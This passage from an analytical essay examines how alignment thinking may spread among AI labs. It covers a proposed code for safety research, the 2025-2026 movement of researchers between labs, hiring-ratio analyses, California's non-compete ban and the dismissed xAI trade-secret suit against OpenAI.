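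There is some evidence that the Alignment Forum shapes what beginners read. Someone who became interested in alignment in late 2021 commented on the Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* that it was the first clear advice they had found. They took it literally and began with the first item on its list, a theoretical series from MIRI, which they found confusing. A later commenter complained that the list contained nothing on interpretability. Yet interpretability was among the favorite topics in the interviews, so the official reading list did not determine what the field found promising.

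Émile Torres, a philosopher and strong critic of the movement, argues that the leading AI companies grew out of a group of utopian ideologies. But Torres told Hendrix that many of their employees either reject these ideologies or don't know how close they are to them. Torres has contacts at DeepMind who are critical of the ideas and work on specific technical problems.

### Stricter rules for safety claims

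In July 2026 Navaie proposed a code of eight principles for safety research, intended for journals, funders and labs. Researchers would register their hypotheses before an experiment, release their code and data, and report failures along with successes. If they withheld something because it was dangerous or commercially sensitive, they would have to list it, explain why they withheld it and say how others might get access. For any major safety claim they would commission at least one independent team to try to refute the result, and reviewers' criticisms would appear beside the paper.

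A reviewer would score each principle 0 if the practice is absent, 1 if it is partial and 2 if the paper clearly meets the standard. In a trial on eight alignment papers, the raters' scores agreed well (κ = 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but nobody has yet tested whether papers with high scores are more often correct. Navaie intends the code to make claims easier to check and does not present it as a certificate that a model is safe.

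Navaie's small pilot study of ten papers suggests that, apart from the missing outside checks, the code would require the most change in reporting how methods perform in the worst case or under attack. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations seriously, but only four reported such results, and all four were about this kind of testing. None of the four papers on RLHF or the two on interpretability did so, although several labs rely on both.

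Today a lab can post a result on a forum within hours and answer objections in the comments. Under Navaie's code, the lab would have to wait for a hostile replication before anyone relied on the result, and a company that adopted the rules alone would fall behind its rivals. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem that journals and funders could help solve by applying the rules to everyone.

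The choice of replicators would also matter. Knight and Leveson found that separate teams can make the same errors, so a second team that reads the same forums as the first could easily miss the same flaw. Navaie's code also calls for audits by people from other disciplines, who are less likely to have learned the field's assumptions from LessWrong.

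## Meta's 2025 hiring campaign and the moves that followed

Reading public forum posts is no substitute for the experience of training a large model. Since 2024, big technology companies have paid fast-rising sums to hire people with that experience from start-ups and from each other. California, where most of these companies are based, does not enforce contract terms that bar departing employees from working for a rival (non-competes), so researchers can move within days. The moves are good evidence that people circulate quickly between labs, but weaker evidence about the spread of alignment ideas, because few of the researchers who made headlines worked on alignment.

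### Hiring a start-up's leaders without buying the company

In March 2024 Microsoft hired much of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept in June, and Google did the same with the chatbot maker Character.AI in August, as Fortune (2024) reported. In such a deal, the large company hires the founders and other key staff and usually pays to license the start-up's technology. The rest of the start-up continues as a separate business.

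Google paid $2.7 billion for a licensing deal that also brought it Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025) reports that days after they left, Character.AI's general counsel, by then its interim chief executive, had to answer questions from about 100 employees at a staff retreat.

According to DT Next, Character.AI's backers made two and a half times their money in two years, and most investors in Adept and Inflection got their money back. These deals also drew less immediate scrutiny from competition regulators than a takeover would have. Scrutiny may now be increasing. In January 2026, the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission announced an investigation of such deals, and Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal cite it in a letter urging the government to act.

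The deals also reduced the number of companies building their own models. Adept stopped building its own after its leaders left. In October 2024 Amazon used another such deal to hire Pieter Abbeel, John Schulman's doctoral adviser, from the robotics company Covariant.

### Meta's offers

Meta started its campaign after Llama 4, its newest model, got a tepid reception. In June 2025 it invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that labels training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new organization called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg announced the organization in a memo that named 11 researchers who had come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*).

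The pay figures come from people with opposing interests. Sam Altman made the first well-known claim on a podcast, and Bloomberg Law reported it in *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses* (2025). Other figures came from Wired, Bloomberg, The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) collected several of them along with Meta's replies.

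| Recipient | Reported offer | Who made the claim | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff | Signing bonuses of up to $100 million | Sam Altman | Its technology chief called the claim "dishonest" |
| Top researchers and executives | Up to $300 million over four years | Wired | Said the claim was false |
| Ruoming Pang (Apple) | $200 million over several years | Bloomberg | Declined to comment |
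| Matt Deitke (Allen Institute for AI) | $250 million over four years | The New York Times | Declined to comment |
| Andrew Tulloch (Thinking Machines) | Up to $1.5 billion over at least six years | The Wall Street Journal | "inaccurate and ridiculous" |

Altman was trying to keep his staff, and Meta had reason to play down what it was paying new hires. The Decoder (2025) suggested that Altman may have wanted to make Meta's recruiting more expensive. Lucas Beyer, one of the researchers who moved, denied getting a $100 million signing bonus. But Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, reportedly told employees that some new hires had been offered $100 million in total pay. A few packages therefore probably reached $100 million, but the billion-dollar offer remains disputed.

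Much of the pay was in stock. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, grants usually depended on performance and could take more than four years to pay out in full, so anyone who left early might forfeit shares, though Wired reported that some grants vested immediately. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* adds that Meta compensated recruits for stock they gave up by leaving another company, so part of a large headline figure replaced money they already expected.

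Pay was already high before Meta's campaign. In early June 2025, Nolan reported that some top OpenAI researchers could earn more than $10 million a year. OpenAI had reportedly offered retention bonuses of over $2 million, plus $20 million or more in extra equity, to keep people from joining Ilya Sutskever's start-up. Even so, a package of $300 million over four years is far larger, at $75 million a year, or about 270 times the salary OpenAI offered its founders in 2015.

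Altman said on June 17 that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers. Within two weeks, Meta had hired at least seven OpenAI researchers. Three of them, Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, had left Google DeepMind only in late 2024 to open OpenAI's Zurich office. The other four were Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren, as Gurman and Wagner (2025) reported in *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team*. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reported that the new lab soon had at least 16 scientists and engineers from other companies, ten of them from OpenAI.

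Ten people were less than 1% of OpenAI's staff, even on the lowest estimate of its size. But Zhao had helped create ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Trapit Bansal, another recruit, had worked on o1, the company's first reasoning model. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, compared the losses to someone "breaking into our home," and the company began to revise its pay. Its stock compensation had already grown more than fivefold the year before, to $4.4 billion, more than its revenue.

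### Short stays and return moves

Some of Meta's recruits soon left. Wired reported that Avi Verma and Ethan Knight returned to OpenAI after less than a month, and Meta confirmed Knight's departure, according to The Decoder. Chaya Nayak, who had managed generative AI products at Meta, also went to OpenAI. Gizmodo relayed a claim that Zhao had tried to return to OpenAI before Meta named him chief scientist of the new lab. Pang joined OpenAI in February 2026, after about half a year at Meta, according to Wallstreetcn's *14 billion yuan can't keep him!* (2026), and OpenAI confirmed the move. His reported $200 million package was tied to targets, so he may have collected much less.

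Mira Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines, lost people to both Meta and OpenAI. Tulloch turned Meta down in the summer of 2025 but joined it later that year. In January 2026 OpenAI rehired two other co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, and an early team member, Sam Schoenholz. Murati reportedly told staff that she had fired Zoph for "unethical conduct." OpenAI's Fidji Simo wrote that Zoph had already told Murati he was thinking of leaving, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about him. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with staff at the start-up told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had more to do with money.

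Zoph left OpenAI again in June. A month later Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year. She said the role had taken a toll on her health, and days later The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. In August Metz left OpenAI for Meta, his third lab in eight months, according to The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back*.

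Google lost two of its best-known researchers in June 2026. Shazeer went to OpenAI, less than two years after the deal that brought him back to Google. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, went to Anthropic, and two AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed. Anthropic was also hiring executives. The hires listed in *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) include co-founders of OpenAI and xAI, as well as Microsoft's president of AI platform.

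In the autumn, some of Anthropic's product staff left for OpenAI. Cat Wu, who led product management for Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, announced her exit in early November and her new job a day later. She now manages OpenAI's core products (凤凰网's *离职消息公布仅一天，Claude Code前负责人Cat Wu宣布加盟OpenAI* (2026)). Thariq Shihipar, a Claude Code engineer, announced on November 26 that he had joined OpenAI too, according to 新浪网's *Claude Code 大牛 Thariq 跳槽 OpenAI* (2026).

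### What the hiring ratios measure

In August 2026, Nolan reported an analysis by the data company Zeki of how many people each lab hired for every one who left. These ratios indicate the overall direction of movement, which individual cases can't show.

| Lab | Arrivals per departure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 | Third quarter of 2026 |

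DeepMind's ratio had been about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left it in the year before the analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Some of the other 40% left to found companies. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the decline coincided with tighter limits on what DeepMind's researchers could publish.

A high ratio can mean that few people leave or that the lab is growing quickly. Suppose a lab loses a fraction d of its staff in a year and still grows by a fraction g. It has to hire enough people to cover both, so

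Arrivals per departure = (g + d) / d = 1 + g/d

Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, OpenAI's by 97% and DeepMind's by 27%. At those rates, Anthropic's ratio of 22 hires per departure implies that about 7% of its staff leave each year, and OpenAI's ratio of 5.7 implies about 21%. These figures are rough because they combine average growth over several years with a ratio for one year. But if Anthropic had lost the same 7% and grown only as fast as DeepMind, its ratio would have been about 4.7. Anthropic seems to lose a smaller share of its staff than OpenAI, but its high ratio comes mostly from growth.

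Nolan also reports that DeepMind had a net loss of specialists in language and multimodal models, but this is based on their shares of leavers (19.2%) and joiners (15.6%), not on numbers of people. At two arrivals per departure, DeepMind would gain about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost, so it would employ more of them even as its staff became less specialized in language models.

In 2025, the investment firm SignalFire measured movement between pairs of labs and found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. SignalFire also found that Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

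The ratio of moves in each direction between two labs can mislead when one lab is much larger. If a lab with 3,000 researchers and a lab with 500 each lose 2% of their staff to the other in a year, the larger loses 60 people and the smaller loses 10. The ratio is 6 to 1, even though researchers at both labs are equally likely to switch. Anthropic was smaller than OpenAI and DeepMind, so raw counts would have exaggerated its appeal. Nolan describes SignalFire's figures as likelihoods, which suggests a correction for size, but doesn't explain how SignalFire calculated them. Anthropic's fast growth would tilt even a corrected ratio in its favor, because it had more vacancies for its size.

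Both sources report that Anthropic gained researchers from its rivals, but neither shows how much those researchers changed the lab. It would help to know what share of a team came from one rival and whether those people had any say over how the lab trained its models. Zeki's count also would not include Wu's move to OpenAI, because it leaves out managers and executives, who may have the most influence over a lab's priorities.

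### A longer record of job moves

In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined a much longer period, from 2010 to 2022. They started with about 535 million employment records, used 213 keywords to identify AI jobs, and traced moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. They counted a move as AI-related if the job the person left was an AI job.

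AI hiring became more concentrated, with the top tenth of companies receiving 55.8% of the AI workers who changed employers in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. The share for other workers stayed near 83%, so AI hiring was approaching the concentration already seen elsewhere. Past hiring also helped companies attract more AI workers. In the study's model, a company's pull on new workers grows with its past hires raised to a power α. For AI workers in the United States, α was 1.046, so a company with ten times as many past hires as another attracts about 11 times as many new ones. For other workers, α was 0.965, so it attracts about nine times as many.

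Yet the companies at the center kept changing, so a small group can take a growing share of AI workers even as its membership changes. Li and colleagues ranked firms with PageRank, which scores a company highly if it attracts workers from other high-scoring companies. Of the American firms in the top tenth for AI one year, 72.6% were still there the next, compared with 90.5% for other kinds of work. In Southeast Asia, only 32.0% stayed in the top tenth for AI.

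DeepMind's recent loss of researchers to Anthropic looks similar, but the study doesn't show whether the pattern holds for frontier labs. It covers only listed companies, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, and it counts DeepMind as part of Alphabet, Google's parent. It also counts robotics and automation jobs at banks, retailers and carmakers as AI jobs. Its data end just as ChatGPT was released.

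The turnover among leading labs could either slow or help the spread of shared assumptions. A lab that stays at the center for only a few years has less time to impose its approach on everyone else, but when a leading lab declines, its researchers take their habits to the labs that replace it. Li and colleagues tracked jobs and company values, not ideas, so their results don't favor either explanation.

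### How many movers worked on alignment

The table below groups 32 people by the work they were known for before they moved. Established outlets reported that each moved from one of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence to another between June 2025 and November 2026. Each person appears once, even if they moved more than once.

| Main work | People | Number |
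|---|---|---|
| Building and improving models | Zhao, Jiahui Yu, Bi, Ren, Beyer, Kolesnikov, Zhai, Bansal, Pang, Tulloch, Zoph, Shazeer, Joel Pobar, Anton Bakhtin, Jack Rae, Pei Sun, Tianhe Yu, Cosmo Du, Weiyue Wang | 19 |
| AI for biology | Jumper, Adler, Pritzel | 3 |
| Products | Nayak, Wu, Shihipar | 3 |
| Running a company | Daniel Gross | 1 |
| Safety | Weng | 1 |
| Research, specialty not reported | Metz, Schoenholz, Guy, Verma, Knight | 5 |

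Lia Guy left Thinking Machines for OpenAI in January 2026, and Gross left Safe Superintelligence, where he was chief executive, for Meta in 2025.

Of the 32 researchers, only Weng was known for safety work. She led OpenAI's safety systems team before she co-founded Thinking Machines. Her reported new job at OpenAI is on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. That is closer to capability research, though her background might lead her to approach it differently. The reports don't give a specialty for five of the other researchers. Even if all five had worked on alignment, the total including Weng would be six.

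The moves reported in the press don't measure how often safety researchers change jobs, because reporters follow famous people and very large pay packages. A junior alignment researcher who switches labs rarely makes the news. The two best-documented moves by people who wanted to work on alignment, Jan Leike's and John Schulman's from OpenAI to Anthropic, came in 2024, before Meta's campaign. Chang (2026) reported in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that one of OpenAI's top safety and policy executives would leave in July 2026.

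### Effects on alignment thinking

Capability researchers can still spread assumptions about alignment, because labs use some of the same methods to make a model useful and to make it safe. Zoph led OpenAI's post-training, the stage that includes preference training, and Bi worked on post-training for models that handle images and audio. Their work rests on the assumption that preference judgments are a sound training signal.

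However, Meta's campaign is poor evidence that the recruits brought this belief with them, because Meta had already used preference training for Llama 2 in 2023, two years before it hired them. They more likely brought practical knowledge of how to do it well. Bansal, who had worked on o1, is more likely to have brought something new, since Meta had no public reasoning model when he arrived. But knowing how to train such a model is mostly about capability, and Meta could have learned the general approach from published work.

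Senior researchers also influence which ideas a lab pursues. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, their contributions include judgment about research directions, experience with enormous experiments and the ability to recruit other scientists. Jumper's case fits the point about recruiting, since two colleagues followed him within weeks. If a well-known alignment researcher attracted colleagues in the same way, a lab could acquire a group with a common outlook all at once.

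Money may weaken this effect. Dario Amodei has reportedly worried that new people are coming to Anthropic for the money instead of the mission. A researcher who moves for pay has less reason to share the new lab's views on alignment. Hiring such researchers could bring useful disagreement, but it could also bring in people who give alignment little thought and accept the lab's existing method. Researchers who leave within a month have little time to change anything.

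Product staff also affect safety by helping decide how much an AI agent may do without asking. Wu recalled that users of the first Claude Code had to approve most actions, whereas it can now carry out large coding projects. She said she wanted to build agents at OpenAI that leave users in control. A product manager who changes companies could bring along a view about when an agent should ask permission, without ever having worked on model training.

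Cat Wu's move to OpenAI will not explain every similarity between the two companies' products. Anthropic combined Claude's ordinary chat with Cowork, its agent for office tasks, in September 2026. 钛媒体's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮* (2026) reports that, before announcing her hiring, OpenAI had told some users it planned to test a similar combination. The two companies were competing for the same business customers, and their products had already begun to converge.

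Competition for researchers may do more to reduce the number of separate attempts at alignment than to spread particular beliefs. Large companies can offer more cash, more computing power and stock that employees can sell sooner, so new labs struggle to keep the people they need. Thinking Machines has lost four co-founders, and Safe Superintelligence lost its chief executive to Meta after turning down a takeover. Neither had shown that its approach to alignment was better, but an unusual approach may need years of work by a stable team before anyone can judge it.

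## California's ban on non-competes and the xAI lawsuit against OpenAI

Thinking Machines could not have used a non-compete to keep its co-founders, because the company is based in San Francisco and California law voids such terms. A former employer can still sue over the improper taking or use of trade secrets, which are valuable confidential information, so the law restricts what departing researchers take with them much more than where they go. xAI brought such a case against OpenAI, and a judge has dismissed it twice.

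### Section 16600

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code contains the ban, which voids any contract to the extent that it stops someone from working in a lawful profession, trade or business. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Contracts in restraint of trade* (2023) dates the policy to 1872. Until then, California had followed the common-law rule, still in force in many other states, that a restraint was valid if it was reasonable. The exceptions are for business owners, such as someone who sells a company and promises the buyer not to compete with it.

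Employers kept putting non-competes in their contracts even though they couldn't enforce them in California. An employee who didn't know that might turn down a better job. The legislature responded with two laws that took effect in January 2024.

California's *Senate Bill No. 699* (2023, LegiScan) forbids employers from signing void non-competes or trying to enforce them, even if the employee signed the contract and worked outside California. Employees can sue for damages, and the employer pays their legal fees if they win. Forty-six law professors supported the bill, and the committee reviewing it knew of no opposition.

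The second law, Assembly Bill 1076, added a sentence requiring courts to void employment non-competes "no matter how narrowly tailored" (Justia, *2024 California Code*, 2024). It also extended the ban to contracts that the restrained worker never signed, which could include a deal between two companies. Employers had until February 14, 2024 to notify current and some former staff that their non-competes were void (JD Supra). A company that breaks these rules also commits unfair competition, so the state's attorney general can take action against it (Morgan Lewis, *California Further Bolsters Its Prohibitions on Noncompete Agreements*, 2023).

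The 2024 laws changed the penalties more than the basic rule. OpenAI's researchers were already free to leave and found Anthropic in 2021.

### What a researcher may take

California employers can still require staff to keep business information confidential, although ArentFox Schiff's *California Employers Face Feb. 14 Deadline and Tighter Noncompete Prohibitions* warns that the line between a confidentiality term and a banned restraint is not always clear. For an AI researcher, the law works out roughly like this:

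| What the researcher has | May they use it at a new lab? |
|---|---|
| General skill, such as diagnosing a failed training run | Yes |
| Methods from published papers | Yes, unless someone has patented them |
| An opinion about which alignment methods will work | Yes |
| The old lab's secret training recipe, even from memory | No |
| The old lab's code, documents or data | No |

Tacit knowledge is the hardest to classify. A researcher who has seen a setting ruin three training runs will avoid it at the next lab, and nobody can make them forget what they saw. The old lab might claim the result as a trade secret if it kept the result secret and the result has commercial value, but it would struggle to find out that the researcher had used it.

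Some American states recognize a doctrine called inevitable disclosure, which lets an employer argue that a former employee's new job is so similar to the old one that they are bound to use the old employer's secrets. California courts reject the doctrine because it would turn an ordinary employment agreement into a non-compete, as the litigator Sarah Tishler explains in *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026). They also hold that possessing a trade secret isn't enough for misappropriation, which means wrongly acquiring, disclosing or using one.

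### What xAI alleged

xAI first sued one of its own engineers. In August 2025 it accused Xuechen Li of stealing secrets about its chatbot, Grok, to take to OpenAI. Li denies wrongdoing. A court temporarily barred him from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he had deleted its confidential information, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer.

In September xAI sued OpenAI itself in federal court. The company alleged that eight engineers and executives had left for OpenAI in quick succession that summer, and that OpenAI had encouraged some of them to bring secrets. The table compares xAI's main allegations with the replies in OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025). The allegation about the finance executive's plan comes from a later version of the complaint, which Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI* summarizes.

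| Former employee | xAI's allegation | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Xuechen Li | Copied source code to a personal cloud account the day after an OpenAI recruiter sent a link to cloud storage | The link led to hiring paperwork, and xAI did not allege that Li sent OpenAI the code |
| Jimmy Fraiture | Copied source code and other confidential material | By xAI's own account, Fraiture deleted the code before starting at OpenAI |
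| A senior finance executive | Brought a confidential plan for expanding data centers to a similar job | Having had access to secrets does not prove misuse |

According to OpenAI, Fraiture was on garden leave from xAI when he deleted the code. A departing employee on garden leave is paid but may not work for the old employer or a rival. So even a California lab can sometimes pay to delay a researcher's move.

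xAI sued under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law. It had to allege that it owned a valid trade secret, that it had taken reasonable steps to protect it, and that OpenAI had misappropriated it. The case turned on the last requirement. A judge who considers a motion to dismiss doesn't decide which side's facts are true. She assumes that the specific facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they make the accusation plausible.

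### Why Judge Lin dismissed the case twice

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint on February 24, 2026. She wrote, "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself" (quoted in Claims Journal, *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now*, 2026).

The judge rejected three grounds for holding OpenAI liable. xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI acquired or used its secrets, or shown that OpenAI induced anyone to steal them. Several employees had talked to the same recruiter on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and had downloaded files while negotiating job offers, but xAI didn't allege that the recruiter asked for the files or made a job conditional on them. OpenAI also couldn't be held responsible as an employer for what Li did, because he had never worked there. Tishler points out that xAI had weakened its case against OpenAI by keeping Li out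 early on, since he never had the chance to use xAI's secrets there.

Lin gave xAI three weeks to fix the complaint. xAI asked for six months to investigate, and she refused, saying it should have looked into the facts before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

The new complaint, filed in March, focused on a presentation that Li allegedly gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said OpenAI wanted secrets about Grok 4, released in July 2025, because OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning and post-training. OpenAI had said in its 2025 motion that the presentation never happened.

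Lin dismissed the case again on June 15. She reasoned that companies routinely ask candidates about their previous work, and that such a question doesn't by itself invite them to reveal secrets. MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her conclusion that xAI was treating a question about experience as encouragement to divulge trade secrets. If such a question were enough, she wrote, employers could be liable whenever they asked about a candidate's past. She also found that xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). This time she did not let xAI amend its complaint, because she considered another attempt "futile."

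The ruling leaves open whether xAI's know-how reached OpenAI. The case ended before discovery, when each side has to hand over internal documents, so nobody examined OpenAI's training code. xAI needed evidence from inside OpenAI to make its accusation plausible, but couldn't demand that evidence until the accusation was plausible. Tishler expects this problem to recur in AI cases. If a rival steals a customer list, the victim may notice when the rival starts calling its customers, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a stolen training method was used to build a language model.

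xAI filed notice of an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on July 13. The same day, OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million toward its legal costs, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* reports. To win, OpenAI has to show that xAI sued in bad faith. It argues that xAI wanted to discourage people from leaving, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026). Whether or not that was the motive, a lawsuit can have that effect even when the employer loses. Li lost a job offer before any court had decided whether he did anything wrong.

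Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on July 10, includes the kind of allegation missing from xAI's. Apple says that OpenAI's chief hardware officer, a former Apple vice-president, told Apple employees to bring designs and prototypes to "show and tell" sessions at their interviews. OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets. If Apple proves its claim, the case would show that California's freedom to hire doesn't let companies ask candidates for a rival's property, but it wouldn't make hiring people for their judgment any riskier.

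### Non-competes at Google DeepMind

British law is less favorable to researchers who want to move. An English court will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than is reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-competes of six months for some British staff and up to a year for some senior researchers, who were paid while they waited. Google said it used such terms selectively.

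A paid non-compete feels much like garden leave to the researcher. The legal difference is that garden leave usually runs during the notice period, while the researcher is still employed, and a non-compete applies after the job ends.

The wording of Senate Bill 699 appears to cover a contract signed in London if the researcher then takes a job in California. But the legislature's findings discuss conflicts with the laws of other American states, and an English court doesn't have to follow a California statute. A researcher who moves from DeepMind to a San Francisco lab before their non-compete expires would therefore be taking a legal risk, especially if they stayed in Britain to work remotely.

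Britain has considered changing its rules. In 2023 the Conservative government proposed a three-month limit on non-competes but did not pass a law. The Labour government reopened the question in November 2025 with a working paper from the Department for Business and Trade, which asked for views until February 18, 2026. Its options would affect DeepMind very differently:

| Option | Likely effect on a well-paid DeepMind researcher |
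|---|---|
| Limit the length of all non-competes | A three-month limit would end the long waits |
| Set different limits by company size | Depends on the limit for large employers |
| Ban non-competes completely | Similar to California |
| Ban them only below a salary threshold | Probably none |
| Combine a salary threshold with a three-month limit above it | A wait of up to three months |

Garden leave could undo part of any reform. The 2023 proposal would not have changed notice periods, so a company that lost its year-long non-competes could ask senior staff to accept longer notice and pay them to stay at home during it.

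### Evidence that mobility spreads knowledge

Ronald Gilson, a law professor, made the best-known argument for California's ban on non-competes in "The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts" (1999). He compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology district around Boston, which had been a serious rival until the 1980s. AnnaLee Saxenian, who studies regional economies, had credited the Valley's success to its open, job-hopping culture. Gilson argued that the ban made this culture possible. Massachusetts enforced non-competes, so an engineer who left a Boston firm might have to wait a full product generation before joining a competitor, while an engineer in California could take what they knew to a competitor immediately.

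Gilson also explained why companies wouldn't give up non-competes by themselves. Every company would like to hire freely from its rivals while preventing its own staff from leaving. If they all use non-competes, each keeps its secrets but learns little from the others. Section 16600 removes that option for all of them at once. Gilson thought trade-secret law did not have the same effect as a non-compete, because trade-secret cases are costly and uncertain and much of what an engineer knows is tacit. The xAI case fits that view quite well.

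Gilson's argument is a plausible account of the history, but it doesn't test the explanation. The two regions differed in many other ways, including their universities, investors and the kinds of computers they made, and comparing two places can't separate the effects of all these differences.

Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer tested one part of the argument in "Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley" (2006). They used the Current Population Survey, a monthly US government survey of households, to measure how often college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers between 1994 and 2001. Living in Silicon Valley raised the monthly rate by about 0.8 percentage points, or 40% of the average, which implies an increase from about 2% to 2.8%. Over a year, the chance of changing jobs at least once would rise from roughly 22% to 29%.

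Computer workers elsewhere in California changed jobs about as often as those in the Valley, which suggests a statewide cause, such as the law, rather than the Valley's own culture. But the researchers found no similar effect in other industries, which section 16600 also covers. The ban may matter only where employers have a strong reason to hire from each other, or something else about California's computer industry may explain the result. The study left out women, and it measured job changes but not what anyone learned from the moves.

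Michigan provided a better test of cause and effect by accident. The state had banned non-competes since 1905, but in 1985 its legislature passed a competition law that repealed the ban, apparently without meaning to. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used this in "Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment" (2009). They followed inventors through patent records, which list both the inventor and the company that owns the patent. They then compared the change in mobility in Michigan with the change in states that went on refusing to enforce non-competes:

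Effect = (Michigan after − Michigan before) − (other states after − other states before)

Subtracting the change in other states removes national trends, such as a recession that makes everyone less likely to move. Inventors in Michigan became about 8% less mobile by comparison. The drop was larger for those with narrow specialties or skills useful mainly to their employer, presumably because they had fewer jobs to go to outside their industry. Alignment researchers are specialists too, and few companies can offer them a frontier model to study, so non-competes would probably restrict them more than the average inventor.

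The Michigan study has two main weaknesses. Patent records show a move only if the inventor files patents at both companies, and Michigan's economy depended on carmakers, which struggled in the 1980s. Marx and his colleagues adjusted for changes in the car industry, but one state's experience may not apply to AI labs forty years later.

Both statistical studies suggest that California's rule increases movement between companies, though neither tracked an idea from one company to another. It is reasonable to assume that people share what they know when they move, and companies' willingness to pay for experienced staff supports this. But the studies can't show how much of what spreads is useful technique and how much is shared mistakes.

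### What the law means for alignment

Trade-secret law protects only secret information, and the five candidate assumptions all appear in public documents. A researcher who leaves one lab convinced that AI will do most of the alignment work can say so at the next lab without breaking any law. The old lab can protect the details of how it applied the idea, such as its training code, collection of human judgments and exact settings. These details affect how well a method works at a particular lab, but labs can keep them all secret from each other and still rely on the same assumption.

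Non-competes delay a researcher without changing what they believe. Practical knowledge about training goes out of date quickly. If half of it became useless every six months, only a quarter of what a researcher knew would still be useful after a year's wait. But they would probably still believe that preference judgments are a sound training signal, and their new colleagues could read about that idea in the meantime. DeepMind's non-competes may protect Google's commercial lead, but they are a poor way to keep DeepMind's alignment research independent of Anthropic's.

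California's ban on non-competes helps ideas spread among existing labs, but it also makes it easier for dissenters to found new ones. Under an enforceable one-year non-compete, Anthropic's founders would have had to wait or stay at OpenAI, and some might have given up. Most of the evidence on spin-offs suggests that founders keep much of what they learned at their previous employer, so there may be fewer new independent approaches than new labs.

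The freedom to move has more direct benefits for safety. Jan Leike, an experienced alignment researcher, left OpenAI and resumed similar work at Anthropic the same month. A one-year non-compete would have kept him out of the field. It would also have weakened the threat to leave, which is one of the few ways staff can put pressure on a lab they think is careless. Researchers who move can also spread knowledge that every lab should have, such as how to catch a model that is deceiving its overseers.

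Trade-secret law can keep that sort of knowledge from spreading. Suppose a lab finds in unpublished tests that a common safety method fails on its newest model. A researcher who moves to a rival can say that they no longer trust the method, but may not be free to share the test results. Federal law protects people who confidentially report a suspected violation of the law to the government, but it doesn't give them a right to warn a competitor that a method both companies use has stopped working. Unless the first lab publishes its tests, the second may have to discover the failure for itself.

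## Google DeepMind's 2025 limits on publication

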